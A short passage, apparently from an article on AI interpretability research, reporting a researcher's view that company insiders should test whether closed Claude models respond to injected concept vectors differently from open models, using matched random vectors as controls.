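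The models most likely to have the ability are closed, so outsiders cannot inject vectors into them. Shiller therefore thinks researchers inside the companies must show that their models differ from the open ones. They could start by running the tests for the rival explanations on the Claude models that did best in Lindsey's experiment, using enough random vectors of matched effect to show where the concept vectors rank among them.
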